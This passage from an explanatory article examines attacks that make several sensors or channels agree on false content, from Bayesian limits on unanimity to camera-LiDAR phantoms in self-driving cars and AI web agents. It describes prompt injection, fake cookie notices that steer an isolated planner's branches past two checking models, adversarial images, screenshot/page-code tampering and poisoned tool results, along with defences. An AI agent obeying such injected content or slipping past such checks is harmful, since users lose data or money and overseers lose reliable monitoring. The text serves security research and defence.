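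Laurence BonJour later argued that agreement could justify belief even if no single witness had any credibility. Erik Olsson rejected this in *Against Coherence* (2005), and a simple calculation supports him. If each witness is as likely to report an event when it has not happened as when it has, each report multiplies the odds of the event by one, so even a thousand reports leave the odds unchanged.

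Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, in *Bayesian Epistemology* (2003), considered witnesses whose reliability is unknown. If there are 100 suspects, two witnesses who guess at random will name the same person only 1% of the time. So when two independent witnesses name the same person, their agreement makes it more likely that they are reliable and that they are right. But Bovens and Hartmann also proved that no measure of how well reports fit together guarantees that a better fit makes the reports more probable, even with everything else equal. Olsson proved a similar result. Both proofs assume independent witnesses, which is the best case for learning from agreement.

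A coordinated attack removes that independence. Witnesses who have agreed on a story will always name the same suspect out of 100. Close agreement on a surprising detail is strong evidence that the reports have a common cause, but that cause could be the event itself or someone who wrote all the reports.

### When unanimity is a warning

Now suppose there is a 1% chance that someone makes all the sensors report the event, whether or not it is happening. Without a real event, the chance that all three sensors report one rises from 0.1% to about 1.1%, nearly all of it due to the attacker. The probability that the event is real when all three report it falls from 88% to about 40%.

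More sensors make the result worse. A fourth unanimous report leaves the probability at about 40%, and ten bring it down to about 26%. Ten honest sensors that are each right 90% of the time will all report a real event only 35% of the time, because usually at least one misses it, whereas the attacker's ten sensors always agree. With still more unanimous sensors, the probability falls towards the 1% it was before any reports.

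If one of the ten sensors does not report the event, the probability that the event is real rises from 26% to more than 99.99%. This attacker always makes every sensor report the event, so a single missing report rules out the attack, and nine uncompromised sensors almost never raise a false alarm together.

*Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) finds the same pattern in police line-ups. It uses earlier experiments in which witnesses picked out a guilty suspect about 52% of the time. If witnesses who choose wrongly choose at random, they pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. The paper then supposes that a few line-ups are biased, for instance because the suspect stands out, and that 90% of witnesses in these pick the suspect, guilty or not. If 1% of line-ups are biased and the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, the probability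 of guilt starts to fall after three unanimous witnesses and never reaches 95%. Even if only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, ten unanimous witnesses are weaker evidence than three.

Gunn and colleagues found a precedent in ancient Jewish law. The Sanhedrin, which tried most capital cases with 23 judges, acquitted any defendant whom all the judges found guilty. The Talmud explains that the court had to delay the sentence until the next day in the hope of finding new arguments for the defence. In Gunn and colleagues' model, the rule also makes statistical sense, because complete agreement suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial. They admit that real judges talk to one another and that some of their own figures are guesses. They generally recommend that decisions requiring a minimum amount of agreement should sometimes also have a maximum.

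Treating unanimity as suspicious works against biased line-ups because the bias doesn't adapt to the rule. But an attacker who knows the rule can make one sensor disagree. In the example with ten sensors, a system designed on the assumption that forgeries are always unanimous would then give the false event a probability close to 1 of being real.

A more careful attacker would make each sensor miss the false event 10% of the time, just as honest sensors miss real ones, so unanimity would no longer be a warning. If the system allows for such an attacker, ten unanimous reports put the probability of a real event at about 50%, and so do nine out of ten. No set of readings from any number of sensors can raise it much higher. If there is a 1% chance that someone forges the event in this way, any set of readings is at least 1% as likely without a real event as with one. The readings can therefore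 multiply the odds of a real event by at most 100, raising them from 1 to 99 to 100 to 99, or just over 50%.

This limit rises only if the event is more likely beforehand or a forgery is less likely. If the chance of a forgery were 0.1% instead of 1%, agreement could raise the event's probability to about 91%. To reach 99%, the chance of a forgery would have to be about 0.01%.

Gunn and colleagues describe a similar limit in cryptography, where a program may have to check whether a number supplied by an attacker is prime. Each round of a common test catches a non-prime number at least 75% of the time, so 64 rounds should miss one with a probability of at most 2⁻¹²⁸. But all the rounds run on the same computer, and they assume that changing a single bit of the program in memory could make it accept every number. They estimate a probability of about 2.6 × 10⁻¹³ that random memory errors would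 change that bit within a month, which is more than 2⁸⁰ times the intended risk. More rounds cannot reduce this risk, but error-correcting memory can bring it close to the intended level.

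## Vehicle sensors made to agree on an object that is not there

A self-driving car's sensors measure different things, so its software has to work out which readings belong to the same object before it can compare them. Attackers can try to defeat this comparison by deceiving one sensor so effectively that the combined result follows that sensor, by putting an object on the road that misleads several sensors, or by deceiving each sensor separately at the same time.

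### How a car combines its sensors

A camera records colour and texture, and shows an object's direction but not its distance. A LiDAR sends out infrared laser pulses and times their reflections to produce a cloud of three-dimensional points without colour. A radar uses radio waves to measure distance and speed. It works in fog and rain but shows less detail.

To match a LiDAR point with the camera image, the software calculates where the point would appear in the image. A point x metres to the right of the camera's axis and z metres ahead appears f × x/z pixels to the right of the image's centre, where f depends on the lens. If f is 700, a point 2 metres to the right and 20 metres ahead appears 70 pixels from the centre. So does a point 3 metres to the right and 30 metres ahead, because both lie on the same line of sight. The software also uses the calibration, which records how the two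 sensors sit relative to each other.

The readings must match in time too. In *SoK*, a review of 121 papers on sensor attacks, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) delayed the LiDAR data from recorded driving by one second. A widely used fusion model then misplaced objects and missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead.

In late fusion, the software detects objects separately in each sensor's data and then matches the detections, for example by checking whether their outlines overlap in the image. In early fusion, it combines the data first, such as by attaching image information to each LiDAR point, and then runs one detector on the result. An early-fusion system may have no separate consistency check. Its neural network learns how much weight to give each sensor, and a disagreement between sensors may only lower its confidence in an object.

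### False points on a real car's line of sight

Researchers had already used lasers to add false points to a LiDAR scan. In *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles*, Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested how well fusion resists this attack. They first added the points without regard to what the camera showed. Against three of four fusion models, these attacks generally succeeded less than 5% of the time. The fourth model did worse, but nearly 40% of its detections were false even without an attack.

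They then placed the false points in front of or behind a real vehicle, on the camera's line of sight to it. They called this a frustum attack, after the pyramid-shaped region of space that a rectangle in the image covers. The camera image shows a car in the same direction as the false points, so the software can match the two. In one example, 20 false points about 7 metres behind a car made a fusion model report the car at the false position. The LiDAR had also returned 238 points from the real car, but this model allows only one object per frustum.

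The attack spoofs only the LiDAR but has much the same effect as a coordinated attack, because the uncompromised camera doesn't directly measure the distance that the attacker changes. A car's apparent size gives some clue to its distance, but the models did not use this well enough to reject the false position.

Hallyburton and colleagues simulated more than 75 million of these attacks on KITTI, a standard collection of recorded driving scenes. For almost every real vehicle 15 to 40 metres away, at least one combination of distance and number of points created a false object nearby. This was true for every model they tested.

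LIFE, an existing defence, compares camera and LiDAR data directly. Hallyburton and colleagues argued from its design that it would miss the attack, because it makes this comparison in the flat image, where the false points line up with the real car. They did not test this, but LIFE's designers had acknowledged that it could miss false points behind or very near real objects. Hallyburton and colleagues also showed with real equipment that a laser could move false points along the line of sight. The laser and the LiDAR under attack both stood still in that test.

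How much one deceived sensor can affect the result depends on the system's design. Zhou, Wu and colleagues (October 2026) tested five camera–radar models in *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, disturbing one sensor at a time. In one model that estimates distances, heavily blurring the camera image increased the average error about fivefold, while adding false radar points equal to half the original data increased it by less than 2%.

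The object detectors resisted false radar points well, partly because such models commonly detect objects in the image first and keep only the radar points that match them. An attacker who also put a matching object in the image might get past this filter, but Zhou and colleagues left simultaneous attacks to future work. Their attacks aimed to reduce overall accuracy rather than create a particular object, so the small effect of the false points is weak evidence that the detectors would resist a carefully placed phantom.

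### One object that misleads several sensors

In *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) attacked both sensors with a single object. They used a computer to alter the shape of ordinary objects, such as a traffic cone, until the software failed to detect them. An object's shape affects both the camera image and the LiDAR scan, so the attacker doesn't have to synchronise two devices. The aim was to make the car miss a real obstacle and drive into it, rather than detect a phantom one.

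The attack succeeded in more than 90% of cases across three types of object, each tested in 100 KITTI scenes. The attacker was assumed to have full knowledge of the fusion software, but objects designed for one fusion system also worked against others about 75% of the time. Cao and colleagues then 3D-printed the objects. The LiDAR software failed to detect a printed object in 107 of 108 frames, and in a miniature set-up the software for both sensors failed to detect one at 85–90% of 20 positions. In a simulator, a car running Baidu's Apollo driving software hit the altered cone in all 100 runs and never hit a normal one.

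The camera and the LiDAR both recorded the cone accurately, but the neural networks failed to recognise it. Because the attack did not falsify the sensor readings, the limit on detecting perfect forgeries doesn't apply, and a better detector could find the cone in the same data.

A third type of sensor does not necessarily stop such an attack. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a separate review of 48 studies, describes a 2024 attack by Zhu and colleagues that used physical objects to interfere with camera, LiDAR and radar at once. Each added sensor makes the object harder to design, but the attacker still has to place only one.

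### A phantom in the camera and the LiDAR

In *Cross-Modal Phantom* (April 2026), Khan and Hasan proposed deceiving a car's camera and LiDAR separately. An infrared projector would put a false object in the camera image while a second device added matching points to the LiDAR scan. The attacker would choose a position for the phantom, calculate where it should appear in the image, and aim both devices accordingly. The attacker would not need to know how the car's software works internally, but would have to estimate the calibration between the two sensors.

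Khan and Hasan simulated the devices' effects, without building the devices, by editing 400 KITTI scenes. They added a car to 200 scenes and a pedestrian to the other 200. In each scene, they inserted a picture of the object into the camera image and a matching cluster of points into the LiDAR scan, at a random plausible position 20 to 40 metres ahead. They ran the edited data through a system built on PointPillars, an existing neural network for detecting objects. They counted an attack as successful if the system reported the right type of object in the intended place with a confidence above 0.5.

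The system accepted 342 of the 400 phantoms, or 85.5%. It accepted 176 of the 200 phantom vehicles (88%), with a mean confidence of 0.75, and 166 of the 200 phantom pedestrians (83%), with a mean confidence of 0.56. Khan and Hasan attribute the difference to size, since a pedestrian produces fewer LiDAR points than a car.

Khan and Hasan call these confidence scores alarmingly high, but the averages include only successful attacks, which had to score above 0.5 to count. The pedestrian average of 0.56 is therefore close to the lowest possible. The median was also 0.56, so about half of the accepted pedestrians scored between 0.5 and 0.56. Khan and Hasan did not test whether a car would brake for an object with such a score.

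### Whether agreement was the cause

The experiment was meant to show that a system accepts a phantom because the camera and LiDAR agree. Testing this requires a comparison with phantoms that appear in only one sensor, but Khan and Hasan do not report such a comparison.

This comparison is especially important because PointPillars was designed for LiDAR alone, and Hallyburton and colleagues tested it that way. Khan and Hasan describe a system that attaches image information to the LiDAR points before PointPillars processes them, but they do not report how much this information affected the detections. If it had little effect, the system might have accepted the same phantoms even if the camera image had not been changed.

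This possibility is worth taking seriously. Hallyburton and colleagues found that false LiDAR points alone often deceived PointPillars when the false object was close to the car. Also, the phantoms in the 2026 experiment were copies of real cars and pedestrians from KITTI's training scenes, which a detector trained on KITTI should recognise easily.

Rerunning the 400 scenes with only the false LiDAR points would help show how much of the 85.5% result depends on agreement between the sensors. If the system still accepted 80% of the phantoms, agreement would account for only about five percentage points, but if it accepted 5%, agreement would account for most of the result. Another test could put the false picture and the false points in different places. A system that relied on agreement should reject many more of these phantoms, even though both sensors would still register a false object.

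The experiment shows that this system usually accepts a phantom when both sensors contain matching data, but not that it would have rejected the phantom if the camera had disagreed.

Khan and Hasan also call the combined data "mathematically indistinguishable from a real object", but their description of the LiDAR scan suggests otherwise. They add false points without removing any real ones, so the scan can still contain reflections from behind the phantom, most of which a solid car would block.

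Some defences look for this kind of error, but Hallyburton and colleagues found they worked poorly. One, CARLO, rejects an object if too many laser pulses seem to have passed through it. It did little against false objects 30 metres away, where fewer pulses reach an object and the error is harder to notice. Another, Shadow-Catcher, checks whether an object casts a normal LiDAR shadow. The team's reconstruction of it wrongly rejected more than 60% of real objects with each of the four fusion models.

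### From edited data to a moving car

On a road, the two deceptions have to reach the car's sensors within the same fusion cycle. Khan and colleagues estimate that the deceptions must align to within about 10 to 50 milliseconds. A car travelling at 20 metres per second moves a metre in 50 milliseconds, which is more than the width of a pedestrian. Calibration errors have a similar effect. If the attacker misjudges the angle between the sensors by one degree, the two halves of a phantom 30 metres away will be about half a metre apart.

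The car's movement also changes where the phantom should appear in each sensor, so the attacker has to keep correcting both signals. Car cameras have filters that block most infrared light, and sunlight and haze weaken the projection further. A stronger beam can overload the camera and spoil the image instead. The false LiDAR pulses need precise timing to appear at the right distance, and some newer LiDARs vary their timing to make this harder.

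Earlier researchers had separately demonstrated infrared attacks on cameras and false signals in LiDARs. Doing both at once, and accurately enough, against a moving car remains untested. Khan and Hasan acknowledge that their simulation leaves out most of these difficulties and say the next step is to build the equipment.

A phantom usually also has to seem close to make a car brake hard, but a real object at close range produces a dense group of LiDAR points, which is difficult to imitate. Zhang and colleagues conclude that faking an object less than 5 metres away remains difficult against modern LiDARs and robust detectors.

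Few studies have tested attacks under these conditions. Zhang and colleagues examined 59 attacks on object detection or vehicle location and found that only four had been tested against sensor fusion. They list coordinated camera and LiDAR attacks among the threats that need more study. Of the 48 studies Khan and colleagues reviewed, only seven covered attacks on fusion, and only a few of those seven attacked several sensors together. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. Khan and colleagues also found that researchers who defeated a single sensor often recommended fusion as a remedy without testing it. In *Safety in Embodied AI*, a survey of more than 500 papers, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also call the fragility of fusion an overlooked problem.

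### Following objects over time

A phantom that appears in one frame may not affect how a car drives, because the software tracks objects from frame to frame. Many cars use a version of the Kalman filter, which predicts each object's next position from its earlier movement and corrects the prediction with the new reading. The software can ignore a detection that is too far from the prediction.

Suppose a tracker predicts that a car will be 30 metres ahead, with a typical error of 0.5 metres. If it accepts the range that should contain 99% of genuine readings, it allows a difference of about 1.3 metres, so it would accept a detection at 31 metres but reject one at 32. Like other checks for sudden jumps, this one lets a series of small steps through, because each accepted reading shifts the next prediction.

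Hallyburton and colleagues tested this using the 99% limit. In one recorded scene, they added ten sets of false LiDAR points over two seconds to make a stationary vehicle 35 metres away seem to accelerate towards the car. The tracker accepted eight of the ten resulting positions and predicted a collision about a second later. In another test, five sets of points over one second made a vehicle ahead seem to pull away, which could make a cruise-control system speed up dangerously. They also attacked recorded sensor data from a simulated car running Apollo, and the software triggered an emergency stop.

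Khan and Hasan tested separate scenes, so their result does not show whether a phantom would survive tracking. It might survive occasional missed frames. If each frame had an independent 85.5% chance of success, the attack would succeed in at least eight out of ten frames about 83% of the time. But real frames are not independent, and small aiming errors could make the phantom jump enough for the tracker to reject it. Zhang and colleagues note that in an earlier attack on software that predicts other vehicles' movements, sustaining the error for six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

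Tracking can also help an attacker. Zhang and colleagues point out that if a phantom at medium range appears to be heading toward the car, the software may predict a collision and brake, so the attacker doesn't have to create a convincing object at close range. In another test, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker treated the motorcycle as a new object and dropped the nearby car's history, so the software briefly could not predict where that car would go.

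Zhou and colleagues suggest another use for past frames, which they have not tested. When a camera and a radar disagree, the software could compare each with a prediction based on earlier frames to work out which is wrong. This would be less useful against a coordinated attack, because the two sensors would agree and the prediction might already include the phantom.

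## AI agents shown the same false content in the screenshot and the page code

An attacker who adds one false element to a web page changes both the code and the screenshot, because the browser renders the page from its code. By contrast, to fake one object in both a car's camera and its LiDAR, an attacker has to aim two devices and keep them synchronized to within milliseconds.

### Two views with one author

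A web page arrives as HTML, text in which its author describes the headings, links, buttons and pictures. The browser turns the HTML into a tree of elements called the Document Object Model (DOM) and draws the visible page from it. It also uses the DOM to build the accessibility tree, a simpler list of labelled text, links and buttons that screen readers use. An agent receives the drawn page as a screenshot and one of the two trees as page code. Both channels come from what the page's author wrote, although one consists of pixels and the other of text.

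The page code contains some information that the screenshot lacks. *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026), which tests defences on 360 attack pages, gives the example of a link's destination. A request on the screen can look legitimate while its link leads somewhere harmful, and a defence that uses only screenshots lacks the information to detect this. Reading both channels can therefore expose a careless attacker, such as one who puts instructions in the code without displaying them, but it helps much less against an attacker who makes the code and the screenshot match.

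### Altering one view or both

In *Dual-Modality Multi-Stage Adversarial Safety Training*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much an attacker gains from the second channel. They used Gemma 3, an open model from Google with 27 billion parameters, as both the agent and the attacker. The agent had to complete simple browser tasks from the MiniWob++ collection, and its instructions included invented private data such as passwords. At each step, the attacker saw the page and the task and wrote HTML to insert into the page. For example, on a page for choosing a date, it added a false "Date Format Error" box that asked for an email address. An attack succeeded if the agent revealed the private data.

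Liu and colleagues then varied which altered channels reached the agent, running 125 tasks eight times in each condition. The attacker succeeded in 24.1% of runs when only the page code was false, 34.4% when only the screenshot was false, and 35.7% when both were false.

These figures give little support to the paper's claim that a consistent deception across both channels is far harder to detect than a deception in one. Altering both channels added 1.3 percentage points to the result of altering the screenshot alone, less than the standard error of either figure. The agent gave its data away about as often when the page code contained no trace of the box on the screen, so it was evidently not comparing the two. Agreement between channels helps an attacker only if something checks for it. Khan and Hasan's phantom experiment did not compare altering one channel with altering both, so it cannot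 show whether agreement helped the attacker.

As a remedy, Liu and colleagues trained a smaller, 12-billion-parameter Gemma model in three stages. The model first learned to imitate successful runs by the larger model. It then trained on pages with attacks added, each paired with the correct action and with reasoning only about the task that never mentioned the attack. Finally, it trained against a copy of itself that acted as the attacker.

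The training cut the attacker's success rate from 18.9% to 10.8% on held-out MiniWob++ tasks, and from 41.2% to 21.4% on 100 tasks adapted from VisualWebArena, a harder collection. Putting a security warning in the agent's instructions instead cut the rate on the harder tasks to 8.2%, but the agent then completed only 3.1% of those tasks. Combining the training and the warning lowered the rate to 7.2%, and the agent completed 8.2% of the tasks.

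These agents are weak. Even after training alone, the small model completed only 10.2% of the harder tasks, up from 6.2%. The attacker was also a fixed model that had not been trained against the finished agent. The training teaches an agent to ignore whatever the task doesn't call for, which is a different skill from telling true content from false. An agent can't always ignore a cookie notice, because it often has to dismiss one before it can use the page.

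### A planner that never sees the screen

Foerster and colleagues built their fake cookie notice to test a stronger kind of defence. An ordinary computer-use agent looks at the screen before every step, so text on the screen can change what it does next. Attackers can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing instructions in material that the agent will read.

Their design uses two models. A trusted language model, the planner, writes the whole plan as a program before the task begins, and never sees the screen. A second model looks at the screen only to answer questions written into the plan, such as whether a cookie notice is visible or where its "accept" button is. Ordinary software runs the plan and uses the answers to choose between branches that the planner has already written. An instruction on a web page to email the agent's passwords to a stranger has no effect,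 because the plan contains no such step.

The planner has to foresee every situation the agent might meet. Its plans averaged 213 lines of code, with about 40 branches, and roughly half of the steps were fallbacks that a given run would not use. This design makes the agent somewhat less capable. On OSWorld, a standard set of desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed 109 tasks without isolation. With the isolated planner, it completed 62 of those (57%) when given five attempts at each task and counted as successful if any attempt worked. On the first attempt, the isolated system completed 31.

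### Steering the plan from outside

Isolation protects the plan's steps but not the answers that determine which steps run, because those answers still come from a model looking at an untrusted page. An attacker who controls the answers can choose which branch the plan follows, which Foerster and colleagues call branch steering.

The cookie notice is a convenient target because almost every browsing plan includes an early step to look for one, whatever the user wants. At that step, the second model finds the fake notice in the advertising banner and returns its position. The agent then clicks on it and lands on the attacker's site, even though it has followed its plan exactly.

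Sites that host adverts often check where the links lead, so Foerster and colleagues also built a two-stage version. The first fake notice leads to a harmless site that does not check its banners, and a second fake notice there leads to the attacker's page. This works because the plan repeats the same query on each new page, and the planner has no access to the pages, so it can't specify which notice belongs to which site. The attacker can also place the first notice on a page the agent reaches only later in the task.

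An attacker needs only one false answer to cause a redirect like this. To send a payment to the wrong account, the attacker would need several false answers that are consistent with each other, and the agent's plan would already have to include a payment.

### Two checks on the answers

Foerster and colleagues added two checks to catch false answers, borrowing the idea from N-version programming. In the first, another model checks the page code, the proposed click and the original instruction for a mismatch. In the second, a vision model from a different company examines the screenshot and the first model's answer. If either check raises an alarm, the agent stops.

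| | Page-code check | Second-model check |
|---|---|---|
| Attack it faced | Fake notice in a static image banner | Fake notice in an HTML5 banner |
| Attacks flagged | 6 of 10 | 5 of 10 |
| Harmless tasks with a false alarm | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |

Each check faced a different attack, so the figures don't show which check is better or how many attacks the two would catch together. The difference comes from who writes the code around an advert. For a static banner, the advertiser supplies only an image and a link, and the standard code around them includes a frame labelled "Advertisement". The advertiser can't change that label, so the page-code check can rely on it for this attack. An HTML5 banner lets advertisers supply their own code. In the page code that the agent received, a cookie frame replaced the "Advertisement" frame, which removed the page-code check's only clue.

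Because the samples are small, six out of ten is compatible with a true detection rate of about 26% to 88%, and five out of ten with 19% to 81%. An attack could also go unflagged and still fail. Some plans asked specifically for a button, which a static banner cannot contain, so the search found nothing to click. Foerster and colleagues suggest that such narrower questions could themselves be a defence.

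The false-alarm counts are hard to interpret because a task is counted if any of up to five attempts at it set off the check. All but one of the false alarms came from browsing tasks, where each check stopped three of eight tasks after flagging a real cookie notice as fake. The exception was a spreadsheet cell that the page-code check flagged as a malicious overlay. Making either check stricter would stop more legitimate tasks in this way. Adding both checks raised the cost of running the 17 tasks from $5.40 with the isolated planner alone to $18.37.

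### An image that changes the model's answer

The second-model check relies on a known weakness of one kind of attack, in which the attacker adjusts an image's pixels so that a particular model misreads it. An image made for one model seldom works on a different one, so a second model should read the image correctly.

To make such an image, the attacker needs a copy of the target model. The attacker chooses the words the model should produce, calculates how a small change to each pixel would affect their probability, adjusts the pixels, and repeats this many times. The result can look like meaningless noise to a person.

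Foerster and colleagues made a banner of this kind for a page on a drug-information site, where the agent's task was to open a database of natural products. The banner caused UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, to choose the link to one drug instead and to explain that the drug was classed as a natural product. The answer passed both checks, even though the researchers had set them strictly, accepting many false alarms for the sake of security.

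The attack passed the checks because the attacker can choose any answer, including one that the checks will accept. If the model had returned the banner's position, the page code would have shown a click on an advert. The attacker instead picked a genuine link elsewhere on the page, so the page code confirmed that the link was there, and the explanation fitted the instruction. The second model could read the screenshot correctly and still accept a plausible answer, so the banner did not have to deceive it.

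Unlike in the fake cookie notice case, the screenshot and the page code were both accurate apart from the noise in the banner, and the right link was visible in them. As with the altered traffic cone, the limit on detecting perfect forgeries doesn't apply, and a more capable checker might have flagged the database as the better choice. A checker that answered the question itself before seeing the first model's answer would also have been harder to sway.

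The evidence is a single demonstration, with no reported success rate, on one page against one small model whose internals the attacker could access. Foerster and colleagues left the problem of making images that deceive several models at once to future work. Another practical obstacle is that real pages change between visits. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) addresses this by optimising the image over many rearranged versions of a page, so that the agent keeps choosing the attacker's content when the items around it change.

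### When the two views disagree

Comparing channels is more useful when an accident or an attacker has changed only one of them. But Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Do GUI Agents Believe Their Eyes?* that agents often don't make the comparison. They built 735 test questions from real web, mobile and desktop screens, each about something visible, such as the text on a highlighted button. In one group of 120, they changed the matching text in the page code but not the screenshot, so a button might read "Reservations" on the screen and "Budget Truck" in the code.

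Given only the screenshot, the seven models in this test answered 85% to 93% of the questions correctly. Given both the screenshot and the page code, they switched to the false text in the code on 30% to 75% of the questions they had answered correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did so on 51%. Removing the one conflicting value from the code usually restored the correct answer, so the models could detect the button in the screenshot but gave more weight to the text in the code.

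Page code and screenshots can also disagree without any tampering. Zhang and colleagues collected 225 mismatches from 38 live websites, many of them in clocks, counters and price tickers that had changed between the capture of the code and the screenshot. When the code was outdated in this way, models followed the old value up to 88% of the time. Agents that formed a wrong belief at the first step of a longer task recovered in at most 3% of cases.

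Zhang and colleagues compared four remedies. Warnings in the prompt failed to prevent wrong actions, and a stricter scheme that required proof from both channels improved safety by making the agent refuse to act. Only a consistency check that made the agent look again after a conflict reduced both task failures and wrong actions caused by the false text. This is good evidence that such checks help when one channel has not been falsified. But the check needs some tolerance for ordinary mismatches, because in one hand-checked collection of Android screens, 37.4% had at least one element in the code with no visible counterpart.

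These results differ from those of the Gemma experiment, in which false screenshots did more harm than false code, but the two experiments measured different things. Zhang and colleagues asked models to report a value, which text supplies in an exact form, while the Gemma agents had to resist a request for private data. Zhang and colleagues also define the correct answer as whatever the screen shows, but some attacks falsify the screenshot, so neither result means that a designer can simply trust the screen.

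*Visual Confused Deputy* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack on computer-use agents. In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into misusing its authority. In this attack, someone who has compromised the software that passes screenshots to the model swaps the pictures of two buttons. The model clicks on what looks like "Acknowledge Alert" but actually presses "Admin: Reset Credentials". The swap takes eight lines of code, and the resulting click resembles an ordinary mistake because computer-use agents often click on the wrong thing.

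The defence is a separate program that checks each click before it takes effect. It compares the picture around the click and the agent's stated reason for clicking with stored examples of permitted and forbidden actions. On 260 screenshots from professional software, the best version relied on the picture and used the text to block additional clicks. It caught 87.4% of simulated wrong clicks and blocked 11.2% of correct ones. A version that required the picture and the text to match caught 69.9% of the wrong clicks and blocked 28.5% of the correct ones.

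A second test used plain grey buttons, such as "Send", that look the same whether the action is harmless or harmful. Checking the text caught all of the harmful clicks and checking the screenshot caught none, so a rule that blocked a click only when both checks flagged it would have caught none. When channels cover different dangers, a flag from either one is worth acting on.

The program needs access to the real screen, since a doctored screenshot would mislead it too. The text test was also easy in one respect, because the agent's reasoning openly mentioned things like sending stolen keys. An agent that believes it is accepting a cookie notice would give no such sign. Liu and colleagues do not model an attacker who tries to evade the program.

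### Changes between the look and the click

An agent's view of the screen can also become outdated before the agent acts. Xu (2026), in *Temporal UI State Inconsistency in Desktop GUI Agents*, measured an average of 6.51 seconds between the screenshot and the click for an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6, with a range of 3.18 to 13.23 seconds over ten tasks. An attacker whose software is already running on the same desktop can change what is under the pointer during that time.

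In one attack, a hidden window appeared over a shop's "Place Order" button one second after the screenshot. Claude clicked on the attacker's window in all 45 trials, GPT-4o in 57.8% of trials, and Qwen3.6-plus in none. The rates differed only because the models aimed at slightly different points, and the attacker could have moved the window. Another attack laid a transparent sheet over the web page without changing how the page looked. Claude's click then sent the order form to the attacker's address, again in all 45 trials.

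Xu's defence takes a second screenshot and a list of open windows just before the click and compares them with the first. It stopped all 180 attacks that used windows or notifications, with no false alarms and a delay of less than a tenth of a second. But it stopped almost none of the attacks that used the transparent sheet, because the two screenshots were identical. Comparing the page code before and after should have shown the new element.

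Checking the page repeatedly works against content that changes between looks, because the first look serves as an honest channel. It would not help against the fake cookie notice, which is on the page from the agent's first look until it clicks.

### Agents whose tools return false information

Many agents never look at a screen. They call tools, such as a search engine or a database, and treat the results as facts about the world. In *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?* (Zhan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), the attacker sits between the agent and its tools and can rewrite what the tools return. The agent can look for inconsistencies, but it has no independent way to find out the truth.

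Zhan and colleagues tested five models released in 2024 in more than 11,000 runs. In the first set of experiments, agents judged whether claims were true using ten retrieved passages, some of which the attacker had written. Without an attack, the agents were wrong 7.9% of the time. With one false passage in ten, they were wrong 40.2% of the time, excluding cases where they declined to answer. Three false passages raised this to 55.8%, but five raised it only to 57.9%. False passages in the neutral style of a news agency misled the agents more often than those written as rumours or in a formal style with many citations.

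The second set of experiments used a real network of academic papers and their references, to which the researchers added fake papers that cited one another in a loop. An agent could follow the references round the loop until it had used up its ten tool calls. GPT-4o entered this trap in 94.6% of runs and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 25.3%. Llama 3 entered it in only 5.6%, but it hardly used its tools. It followed references far enough for a fair test in just eight runs, and entered the trap in seven of them. Resistance to false passages did not predict resistance to traps. For example, DeepSeek-V3 was misled by half-false search results more often than GPT-4o but entered fewer traps.

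The attacks in these experiments were weaker than the threat they illustrate, because at least half of the retrieved passages and most of the citation network were genuine, which left the agents some uncorrupted channels. A single false passage among ten caused most of the harm. This suggests that the models made poor use of the other nine, although genuine passages don't always settle the claim in question. Newer models may well use such passages better, but that would not help an agent whose tools all returned consistent false results.

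### Asking who is entitled to say it

Besides testing whether readings agree, a check can examine where each one came from and whether that source has access to the information it provides. *PIPES* (Kariyappa, Klingler and Suh, 2026) applies this idea to defend agents that use tools.

The main example in the PIPES paper is an agent asked to order from the highest-rated restaurant on a delivery platform. The platform calculates the ratings, but each restaurant writes its own descriptive tags. Attacker Noodles has a rating of 3.9, against 4.5 for Honest Bowl, but its tags claim a platform rating of 4.9. The tag contains no instruction, so a guard that looks for suspicious commands does not flag it, and ordering from the restaurant that appears to have the highest rating matches the user's request. PIPES flags the claim because a platform rating should not come from a restaurant's tags, whether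 or not the number is true.

PIPES examines each tool result before the agent reads it. A language model checks whether each part contains the kind of information expected there and whether it contradicts a higher-ranked source. For structured results such as restaurant listings, the expectations for each field are fixed in advance. Emails and web pages can be about almost anything, so PIPES infers the expectations from what the agent was doing. If the agent has opened its inbox to find a login code from GitHub, the email should contain a code and come from GitHub. In the experiments, PIPES deleted any part that failed either check.

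Kariyappa and colleagues let the attacker rewrite one piece of a tool result up to ten times on each of 195 test cases, and after each failure showed it the reasoning of both the agent and the defence. With Gemma 4 as the agent, the average attack success rate over six groups of tasks fell from 84.7% without a defence to 2.3% with PIPES, which amounts to four successful attacks. With GPT-5.6 Luna, a stronger target, it fell from 21.6% to 1.1%. On tasks without an attack, Gemma's average score was about two percentage points higher with PIPES, at 92.5%, and Luna's was 2.5 points higher, at 86.5%.

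The same reasoning would help with the fake cookie notice. An advertiser has no authority to display another site's cookie notice, even if the screenshot and the code agree. But the agent would need evidence of who supplied the banner from a source the advertiser couldn't alter, such as the browser's record of which server sent it. The "Advertisement" label failed in the HTML5 attack because the advertiser's code could displace it.

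PIPES checks whether a source is entitled to make a claim, so it may miss a false claim from a source that is entitled to make it. For example, it may accept a restaurant's tag that calls a spicy dish mild, because the tags are meant for restaurants to describe their own food. Kariyappa and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. Their attacker controlled only one part of one tool result at a time, and they did not test an attacker who falsifies several sources together or compromises the evidence of where information came from. In the second case, the ranking of sources could help the attacker, because PIPES might delete an accurate lower-ranked entry that contradicts a false rating from the platform itself.

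## What makes a false but consistent set of readings hard to produce

To fake a whole state of the world, an attacker has to alter the readings on every channel and know what each would show if that state were real. Designers can make both harder by placing sensors so that few false sets of readings are consistent, comparing outside signals with measurements of a vehicle's own motion, sending unpredictable challenges, and signing data at its source. Satellite navigation has the longest record of such measures and of attackers' responses to them.

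### Where a forger can stand

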